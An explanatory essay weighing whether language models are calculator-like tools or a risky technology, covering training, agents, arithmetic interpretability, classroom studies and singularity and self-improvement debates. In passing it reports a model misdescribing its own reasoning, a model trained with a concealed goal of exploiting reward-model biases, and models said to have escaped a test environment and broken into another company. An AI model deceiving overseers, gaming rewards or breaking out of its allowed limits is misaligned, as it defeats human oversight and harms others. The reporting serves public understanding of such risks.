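# Are language models ordinary tools or a risky technology? How to decide

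## Language models, calculators and the disputed question

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are assistants that run on language models. Some people see these programs as tools like calculators and spreadsheets, which are useful and open to misuse but need no special rules. Others compare them to technologies like nuclear power, which societies test and restrict before anything goes wrong because afterwards may be too late. Part of the disagreement arises because "language model" can mean a trained network, a chat assistant, or a program that works for days on somebody's computers, and a conclusion about one of these may not hold for the others.

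### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones; "unbreakable" might become "un", "break" and "able". The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Mongolia is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on the first piece of "Ulaanbaatar".

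The parameters start random. Developers then feed in an enormous amount of real text, and at each position they score the network by the probability p that it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −ln p, so a network that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. An algorithm works out which way a tiny change to each parameter would lower the penalty, then shifts all the parameters that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty falls as the network picks up whatever helps it guess the next token, including grammar and geography, which nobody programs in.

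This first stage produces a *base model*, which does little more than continue text. If you ask it for the capital of Mongolia, it may well continue with another quiz question, because questions on the web often appear in lists.

Developers train the network further so that it answers requests. They show it example instructions with good responses and apply the same penalty to the responses. They then train it by reward. The model writes several answers to one request, and people rank them or a program checks them, for example by testing whether code passes its tests or a sum is right. An algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the answers that scored well and lowers it for those in the rest, usually while keeping the new model from drifting too far from the old one.

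Reward training matters to the dispute because it changes what "predicting the next token" means. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now lean towards whatever earned reward, instead of estimating what a human author would have written next. So "it only predicts the next word" fairly describes how the model produces its output, but is a rather poor guide to what the later training selected for.

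### One network as predictor, chat product and agent

The network itself only turns a string of tokens into probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a small program picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the string and runs the network again. The network and this program together make up the text predictor, which few people outside the field ever use in this bare form.

A chat product adds more software around the network. The company places its own instructions before the user's first message and filters some requests and replies. At every turn, the software sends the whole conversation so far back through the network, because the parameters do not change while people chat. Products that use the same network can have very different software around it. Anthropic stated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its two new products are one underlying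 model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. To use Mythos, an organisation must apply and show that its work in those fields is beneficial.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it takes a series of actions towards a goal. *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (Willison, 2023) describes the simplest version, a chatbot with a search engine attached. The model writes a search request. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, where the user doesn't see them, and the model then uses them to write its answer. Willison points out that the effect is the same as if the user had run the search and pasted in the results.

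That equivalence holds for one search, but it weakens as the loop gets longer and the tools do more than fetch text. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model might request some files, propose an edit, request a test run, receive the error message and edit again, until the tests pass or the software hits a limit. The programmer made one decision at the start, and the files have changed by the end. If the same loop has access to email or a payment system, its steps also have effects outside the computer.

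Companies now sell a single model in several of these forms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists both models as available in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through an interface for developers. Codex is a coding tool (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), while outside developers decide what to build with the interface. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is an ordinary tool therefore depends on the software around it and what that software lets it access.

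As of early December 2026, these three companies' models for the hardest work are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) announced a preview feature that coordinates a team of agents from a single prompt. Both companies are describing their own products, but METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining how far AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found about two years of progress at the earlier pace in the last year, attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and found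 human researchers still in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers have to take some of this on trust.

### Where "calculator for words" comes from

People began comparing language models to calculators soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In January 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, told Bloomberg, while talking about work, that ChatGPT would be "the calculator for writing". Gaynor (2023), in *An economist predicts that rather than replacing us, ChatGPT will be a "calculator for writing"*, reported that he expected it to cut down the "routine, rote type of work" in writing, but noted that he had not explained which part of writing corresponds to long division.

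By the end of that month the phrase was all over social media, and Romero (2023), in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*, had collected several versions of it. Kelly Gibson, a high school teacher, said she *wanted* chatbots to become calculators for writing, which was a hope rather than a description of what they already were. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalled that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested, and called ChatGPT "a more extreme version of that". Romero objected that the comparison presupposes its conclusion. People know that calculators felt like cheating at first and then became normal, so anyone who accepts the comparison has half accepted that ChatGPT will become normal too, before looking at any of its problems.

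Simon Willison, a software developer, took up the phrase in April 2023 to give more practical advice. He thought people who used ChatGPT as a search engine would get into trouble, because a model cannot hold every fact in its training text. His example was LLaMA 7B, a small model that fits in a 3.9-gigabyte file. Willison advised people to supply the facts themselves by pasting in an essay or article, then asking for a summary, a list of its facts, a punchier wording or a title. The model then operates on the user's words, much as a calculator operates on the numbers someone keys in. In the same post, he conceded a flaw in the comparison that the writer Andy Baio had pointed out to him, which is that a calculator gives the same answer every time and a language model may not.

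Altman also brought the phrase "calculator for words" to a wide public when he spoke at Keio University in Tokyo on 12 June 2023. The university counted about 700 students in the hall. According to the AFP report in The Star, *Homework will 'never be the same' says ChatGPT founder* (2023), Altman said that take-home essays would probably never be the same and that education had a new tool, "sort of like a calculator for words". He said teaching and examining would have to change, as they had before.

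Altman told the same audience that present tools were extremely primitive compared with those a couple of years away, and he again urged safety measures and regulation. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses AI's impact on education in Tokyo* (2023) also quotes him telling the students that he had grown optimistic about global cooperation "to reduce existential risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. His concern about safety is consistent with his calculator comparison, because a machine can change homework as the calculator did and still be dangerous in other hands or in a later version.

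Brynjolfsson made a forecast about writers' work, and Willison gave advice on what to paste into a chat window. They, too, could be right whether or not language models are dangerous. People who now cite the phrase as a reason not to worry are reading into it a claim that none of the three speakers made.

Kohei Itoh, the president of Keio University, who had opened the session with Altman, came closer to the disputed question a year later. In *Higher Education in the Age of AI*, Itoh (2024) wrote that AI is only a tool, then corrected himself in the next sentence by saying that humans are responsible for keeping it in that position. The correction implies that AI remains a tool only if people keep it one, which they could fail to do. Altman's tone has also changed. On 1 December 2026, he told an audience in Las Vegas that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity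 knows of in the universe, according to the news agency PTI's paraphrase in ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

The opposite view is that AI is close to a point after which people may be unable to control it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in November 2026 that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems are less than a year from developing their own successors without human help, and that if this happens that soon, it would probably kill everyone.

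### Hazard, risk and what to measure

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, whether or not it is likely to. A bottle of bleach is a hazard wherever it is kept. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. The bottle poses very little risk in a locked cupboard in a home without children, and much more on the floor of a nursery.

When people can put numbers on the outcomes, they usually summarise the risk as expected harm, multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. This sum can hide differences that people care about. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £10 million both come to an expected loss of £10. Most households can absorb a £100 loss, but hardly any could survive losing £10 million, so it makes sense to consider both likelihood and size. Expected harm is also hard to estimate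 for a new technology, because nobody knows the probabilities well.

A model that can find security holes in software is a hazard in this sense, whoever runs it. Anthropic's two products use the same underlying model but carry different risks, because they have different safeguards and are available to different people.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone seriously tries to get the most out of it. Everyday use reveals little about a model's capability, just as someone who only drives a car on the school run may never learn that it can reach 200 kilometres an hour. Zvi judged in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes people would not find Fable 5.2 appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic recommends for most tasks, but that Fable is worth using when a task is difficult, complex or long. Capability also does not show *propensity*, which is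 what a model tends to do unprompted.

*Autonomy* is how much a system does between one human decision and the next. A hand whisk works only while the cook moves it, but a bread machine mixes, kneads, waits and bakes for three hours after one press of a button. A system can be autonomous without being very capable. The bread machine can do only one thing, and if someone forgot the yeast, it will still run the whole programme and bake a dense, flat loaf. A chat product normally stops after each reply, so the user can catch a mistake before acting on it, whereas an agent may take twenty more steps based on the mistake before anyone checks.

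*Deployment scale* is how many people and organisations use a system, how often, and how much depends on it. A wrong departure time on a family's handwritten note makes that family miss a train, but the same mistake in the national timetable strands passengers across the country on the same morning. If hospitals and schools plan their shifts around the trains, the mistake also affects people who weren't planning to travel.

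## How a language model's answer differs from a calculator's

A pocket calculator and a chatbot will both almost certainly give 95 as the answer to 36 + 59. They reach that answer in very different ways, and how far people can rely on the comparison beyond sums depends on those differences.

### One sum in two machines

Boykis (2024) explains in *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* that a calculator records each key press, converts the digits to binary and holds the numbers in memory until someone presses an operation key. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. The calculator can add them column by column from the right, as children do on paper. In each column it counts the ones, including any carried from the column before. It writes a 1 if the count is odd and carries a 1 if the count is two or more. Here it carries only once, from the leftmost column, and the result is 1011111, which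 is 95.

Each column has at most three inputs, each 0 or 1, so an engineer can check all eight possible cases. If every column produces the right digit and carry, the sum is right for any two numbers that fit in the machine, and nobody has to test 36 + 59 in particular. Real calculators can still have faults. In *Calculators are needlessly bad*, Thimbleby (2000) reviewed one he considered state of the art and found it confusingly designed and badly implemented. But arithmetic determines what the machine should have displayed, so anyone who finds a fault can show that it is one.

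A language model receives the characters "36+59=" as tokens and has to give "95" a high probability, though nobody gives it a procedure for addition. Boykis supposed that a model's answer depends on how often the sum appeared in its training text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers later searched Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features strengthen which others as the model produces an answer.

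They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the total, here about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they raise the probability of the token 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same "6 plus 9" feature at work in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year it began gives the year of publication. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does the adding.

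Anthropic's researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them without such guidance.

Later work has found similar machinery in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, published *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, about Llama 3.1 8B. That model places each number on several circles, which record its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds separately on each circle. For 36 + 59, it adds 6 and 9 on the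 circle for 10 and gets 5, while the circle for 100 gives a less precise reading of the whole total. This looks rather like the two paths in Claude. To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 using the same circles, and converts 14 back into February. Goodfire could change the model's answers by moving its position on the circles, but only by making the signals many times stronger than normal, and it calls its own account incomplete.

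These methods work even on sums the model has never seen. But nobody can verify them by checking only eight cases, and they fail on longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. It got about 86% of the digits right, and most of the wrong digits were off by one.

The carry seems to be the cause. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs to know what the columns on the right will carry before it has written them. Wen and colleagues measure the pressure to carry into a column as

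Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the tens column of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. On their account, the model holds an estimate of Φ plus some random noise, and rounds the result down. They put the noise at a standard deviation of about 0.05. A value of 1.5 is then quite safe, because it is far from both 1 and 2. At 0.98, however, their formula predicts that the noise will push the estimate past 1 about a third of the time, and the model will add a carry that should not be there.

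*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small language models on 16,991 multiplications, the largest of which were three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Without tools, the models got between 25% and 61% right. The wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. On a £40,000 invoice, that would be a £440 error, and the total would still look ordinary. The models behind commercial chatbots are far larger, do better, and often use a tool for larger calculations.

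### Right answers and repeatable answers

For any calculation a calculator performs, such as 36 + 59, everyone agrees in advance on what counts as a correct answer. The same is true of some requests to a language model, such as code that has to pass a set of tests, but not of a contract summary or advice about a persistent cough. For those, a developer cannot write down the correct output for every input, let alone prove that the model produces it.

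This difference affects risk because people act on errors they cannot recognise. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025) writes in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* that tools such as ChatGPT handle mainstream English but routinely reword or erase other varieties. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter may get it back in a different variety of English, and there is no answer key to mark the change as a mistake.

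Giving a language model the facts makes it less likely to invent details but doesn't stop it from inventing them. Willison, who recommended this approach, found two 2023 search chatbots adding made-up details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

A calculator displays an error when given an impossible request, such as division by zero. Anthropic found a somewhat similar mechanism in Claude, a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to answer that it has too little information. When a question concerns a well-known person, a "known answer" feature switches the circuit off. But if the model recognises a name and has learned nothing else about the person, the circuit may switch off anyway, and the model then makes up an answer. The researchers reproduced this fault by artificially activating the "known answer" feature, which led the model to answer that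 Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess.

Willison conceded that his comparison is flawed because a language model can give different replies to the same question. Replies vary mainly because the software picks each token partly at random. Before each pick, it adjusts the model's probabilities using a setting called *temperature*, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "94" a probability of 0.1. At T = 2 the chance of "95" falls to 0.75, and at T = 0.5 it rises to almost 0.99. At temperature zero the software simply takes the most probable token every time.

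Even then, a model on a company's servers can give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last decimal place, and a server may change the order depending on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

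For most users this is only an inconvenience, because a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Bolton and colleagues always took the most probable token, so rerunning their test should produce much the same wrong products. Calculators can be repeatably wrong too. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much?* describes an American experiment in which researchers gave students rigged calculators. In the article's example, a student calculating the 1994 age of a woman born in 1942 gets 60 instead of 52. Only about one in five of the 120 students noticed anything wrong.

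Variation in a model's answers affects risk because testing can miss rare harmful behavior. If a model does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, a test of a hundred runs will miss it about nine times in ten. Over a million uses, it will happen about a thousand times.

### Uses, inspection and tools

Anthony Bucci objected to Willison's phrase for another reason, and Willison added the objection to his post in December 2023. Bucci wrote that a calculator has well-defined uses and a well-defined interface, and that people understand what will happen when they press its keys. He wrote that chatbots that run on language models have "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases".

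Bucci's objection is partly about convenience, since an empty text box gives a newcomer very little idea of what will work, and partly about risk. Someone assessing a machine's risks usually starts with what people will do with it, and a calculator has few uses. Rodriguez Louro points out that language models serve as agents, companions, therapists and "boyfriends", and a developer may learn of such a use only after many people have taken it up. Still, an open-ended set of uses doesn't make something dangerous, since paper has one too. Bucci's objection shows that nobody can prove a language model safe by going through a list of its uses, but not that any of those uses could do serious harm.

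A language model is also much harder to inspect. The tracing that revealed Claude's two paths for addition took a few hours of human work per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Wen and colleagues trained small programs to read the column total and the carry from Qwen3-4B's internal activity, then overrode any digit that did not fit. Accuracy rose from about 86% to just under 90%, so the correct information was often there but could be recovered only some of the time.

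Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reliably show how it did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that models' reports about their own internal states are often inaccurate, and that even an accurate report may only repeat what training taught the model about itself. The account of carrying the 1 was harmless. In another test, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, producing steps that led to the hint.

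How a machine reached 95 hardly matters for homework, but it matters for risk when a developer needs to know whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the programs that score models in training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when people asked about it directly, but the researchers found features for it by looking inside the network, a kind of check that calculators don't need.

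The last difference, the ability to call other tools, can lower the risk as well as raise it. A model with access to a calculator can send it 36 + 59 and copy out the result, which makes the addition as reliable as the calculator's. The model can still choose the wrong sum or miscopy the result. Tools therefore make up for much of the model's weakness at arithmetic, and they can do the same for other tasks where a program can check the answer. But a model that runs as an agent may also be able to send an email or delete a file, which a calculator cannot do.

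### "Schools feared calculators too"

People who compare language models to calculators to reassure others often have schools in mind. Rodriguez Louro quotes Sam Altman recalling that critics wanted to ban calculators because they thought mathematical education would be over if nobody had to work out a sine by hand. The argument is that fears about language models will prove just as groundless.

In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that some parents and teachers feared children would become so dependent on the machines that they would never really learn to add or multiply. Calculators had reached perhaps 20% to 50% of American elementary classes by then.

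There was already good evidence against it. In 1986 Hembree and Dessart had published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covered 79 research reports comparing students who used calculators in school mathematics with students who had none. About half the studies found no significant difference in achievement. Taken together, all the studies showed gains at most grade levels, and practice with calculators did not harm students' calculating skills, even on pencil-and-paper tests.

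The best-known trial of chatbots in school mathematics also tested students without the machine, but the result was different. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students across three grades in Turkey. Some students practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot, some with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning, and a control group used neither. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4. On an exam taken without the chatbots, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. This harm was largely absent among students who had used GPT Tutor. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

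According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students who had AI help, even the strongest, overestimated how much they had learned.

There is more evidence on calculators than on language models. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 reports, and Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, later pooled 53 studies. The trial in Turkey is one experiment, with a model that is now several generations old. Later work mostly agrees with it but is less rigorous. FutureEd describes a working paper of June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. It also warns that the paper has not been peer reviewed and does not settle how large the harm is. Microsoft, which sells AI tools and has no obvious reason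 to exaggerate their harms, reviewed the research in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) and found studies in which general-purpose chatbots without any teaching safeguards damaged students' critical thinking.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the machines take over different amounts of the exercise. Melton, one of the teachers in the Los Angeles Times article, liked students using calculators because "it frees them to think about how you go about solving the problem". A calculator does the arithmetic, but the student still has to work out which arithmetic to do, whereas a plain chatbot can do both. If this is right, GPT Tutor did better because its safeguards left some of the thinking to the student, and the calculator precedent should apply to chatbots that schools set up in that way. It gives no reason to expect that students with an ordinary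 chatbot will be fine. It also has no bearing on harms outside the classroom, since nobody feared those from calculators.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University in Australia, thinks "word calculator" is a good description in a different sense. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, he argues for focusing on the practice of calculating rather than the object that does it. English speakers say "strong tea" rather than "powerful tea" because they have heard it much more often. Linguists call such habitual pairings collocations. Language models calculate such patterns on an enormous scale, and Milak complains that companies hide this by calling it "thinking" or "dreaming".

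A language model calculates every token, but we can infer very little about its risk from that, because missile guidance software also only calculates. Calculating word patterns can also involve more than picking a likely next word. Anthropic asked Claude to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and found that the model had chosen "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

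The calculator comparison works best as practical advice. The 2024 preprint *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* concludes that the phrase discourages people from treating a chatbot as a search engine, but does little to show them how to use one well. The comparison also holds when a model passes arithmetic to a real calculator, and when schools design the tool around what students need to practise.

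Comparing language models to calculators doesn't show that the models are safe. People can trust a calculator without supervising it because it has one right answer for every input, a short list of uses, and a procedure that its makers can check completely. A language model has none of these across the range of things people ask of it. A particular model may still be safe, but someone has to check. Rodriguez Louro worries that calling a model a "calculator" leads people to skip this step, because a neutral tool "needs no accountability, no audits, no shared governance".

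## What it would mean to cross an irreversible threshold

Nobody ever claimed that the pocket calculator took humanity past a point of no return. Several leaders of AI companies have made roughly that claim about AI, and other people reject it just as firmly. They often talk past each other, because "we have crossed a threshold" can mean at least four things:

- AI systems' measured abilities have jumped instead of growing at their usual pace.
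- AI systems are improving AI faster than people can follow.
- Society depends on AI so much that it will not give it up.
- Governments and companies have lost the practical power to restrain AI, for instance because anyone can download a dangerous model.

A threshold is a level at which the right treatment of a technology changes. A jump in the technology's abilities might justify such a change, and so might a society's heavy dependence on it. One can happen without the other, since a society can depend heavily on a technology that has barely improved in decades. A jump in abilities also isn't always irreversible, because a company can withdraw the model.

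### The event horizon and the singularity

Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get back out. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The rest of the essay is much milder. Recursive self-improvement means that AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Altman called AI tools that help researchers build better AI a "larval version" of this, and added that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the whole change would turn out to be "one smooth curve".

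"Singularity" is an older word with a stricter meaning. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* traces the idea to the statistician I.J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that each design a better successor, faster than humans can follow. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge later described the result as a point beyond which nobody can predict the future.

Three leaders of AI companies used the word "singularity" in 2026, and they did not all mean the same thing by it. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of current agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk, who had been saying since January that the singularity had arrived, said so again in July. His reason, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), was that AI is "already superhuman at many things". On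 25 July Sam Altman of OpenAI told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he expected it to be hugely positive. He said this days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that, in the same interview, Altman said no single moment had been the tipping point and that the curve "can go one way or another". If so, the outcome is still open, whatever Altman thinks humanity has passed.

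The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared the singularity to a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he told Business Insider that someone falling in would glide over the event horizon while everything still seemed the same as before. He did not say this had happened. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from experience, and he likened working with one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. If his black hole comparison is right, an ordinary-looking week is not evidence for or against a crossing.

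In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he tried several definitions. If it means growth beyond human control, he wrote, "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off". The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test that a person at OpenAI had launched, and the usual guardrails were missing. If the singularity means Good's machine that far surpasses any human, Marcus thought such a machine should manage the ten tasks he had listed for a bet 18 months earlier. By his count, AI could do no more than two. He doubts there will ever be a single magic moment, and is certain there won't be one this decade.

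Sinha (2026) goes further in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, arguing that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail law-making. That is a good reason to set aside black hole metaphors and look at what people can measure.

### A jump in measured ability

A smooth gain can look like a jump. Suppose an agent has to get ten steps right in a row to finish a task, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. At 0.90 per step, it finishes 0.90¹⁰ of its tasks, or 35%. At 0.99, it finishes 90%. If each new model halves the error per step, from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%, the share of finished tasks rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 60%. Someone who counted only finished tasks would report that the first model could not do the job and that the ability then appeared suddenly.

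Researchers argued about this for several years. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of short sums, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

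In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford University replied that the jumps came largely from the scoring. The arithmetic test gave no credit unless every digit was right, which works much like the ten steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the abilities people had called emergent in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

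Later work gave each side some support. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their training loss, a measure of prediction error, falls below a certain value, even when answers are scored on a continuous scale. Schaeffer and other colleagues found that year that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one.

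Partial credit for unfinished tasks helps researchers forecast, but it is much less useful to someone worried about a ten-step cyberattack. An attack that fails at step seven may do little harm, while one that completes all ten steps may do a lot. A sudden rise in completed tasks can therefore change the risk even if nothing inside the model has changed suddenly.

The figures for 2026 show fast growth rather than a sudden jump. METR measures the longest task an AI agent can complete at least half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. According to Shivam, this length rose from about four minutes for a March 2024 model to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. It doubled between seven and eight times in about two years, or roughly once every three months. AI will cross any length chosen in advance, such as one working day, on some particular date, but the curve need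 not change on that date. METR later found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that the curve has since become steeper. That acceleration is important if it lasts, but it is still not a sudden jump.

Musk's claim that AI is "superhuman at many things" is true but doesn't help much in identifying a threshold. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that humans and machines can't be compared on a single scale of ability. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, so it passes "human level" at a different time for each task.

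Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more generally that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks, is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly worked and soon contributed to the end of a war. They argue that no level of AI capability stands out as the one that matters, so people could not observe AGI's arrival, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. In their view, the effects would not be immediate either, because they would depend on what people build around a system and what they let it control, and because new technologies spread slowly. People could therefore call a system transformative only in hindsight.

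This is persuasive as an argument about measured ability, and the 2026 figures fit it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that AI development has no critical point after which humanity cannot stay in control. They argue that capability is separate from power, so a system can be very capable without anyone giving it much power. That argument works only if people continue to decide how much power AI systems get. Those who worry about runaway self-improvement, dependence or dangerous models in public hands doubt that this will continue.

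### When AI improves AI

METR (2026) noted in July that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some use it for any feedback from one model's abilities to the next model. Others reserve it for feedback so strong that growth becomes faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involved. It has plainly begun by the loosest definition, but nobody has shown it by the strictest.

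Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore avoid the term and ask when progress would be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their basic model, better algorithms let developers train a more capable AI on the same chips, and the more capable AI helps researchers to find still better algorithms. Against this, researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. The loop sustains itself if

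(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate that the return to research is about 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort has gone with a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same ability, while research effort has also roughly tripled.

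They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The last factor is about 6.5 on that scale, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Cunningham and colleagues' back-of-the-envelope estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and developers have to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

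The 15% and 9% figures are both rough, especially the 9%. AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing they use to run models for research, and the evidence on productivity is mostly self-reported by staff. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The return also seems to be rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

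On this model, an intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, though Good thought it unquestionably would. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can speed up only one of them. However fast that one becomes, the total cost can fall by at most half, and further progress then depends on improving the other. Experiments that need scarce chips, or data that nobody has collected, could limit progress in the same way. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most work in the wider economy, in which case the acceleration would be narrow. METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, finds none of these obstacles overwhelming.

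In one simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result is more dramatic than that of Cunningham and colleagues but compatible with it, because Davidson and colleagues assume full automation and ask what follows, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now.

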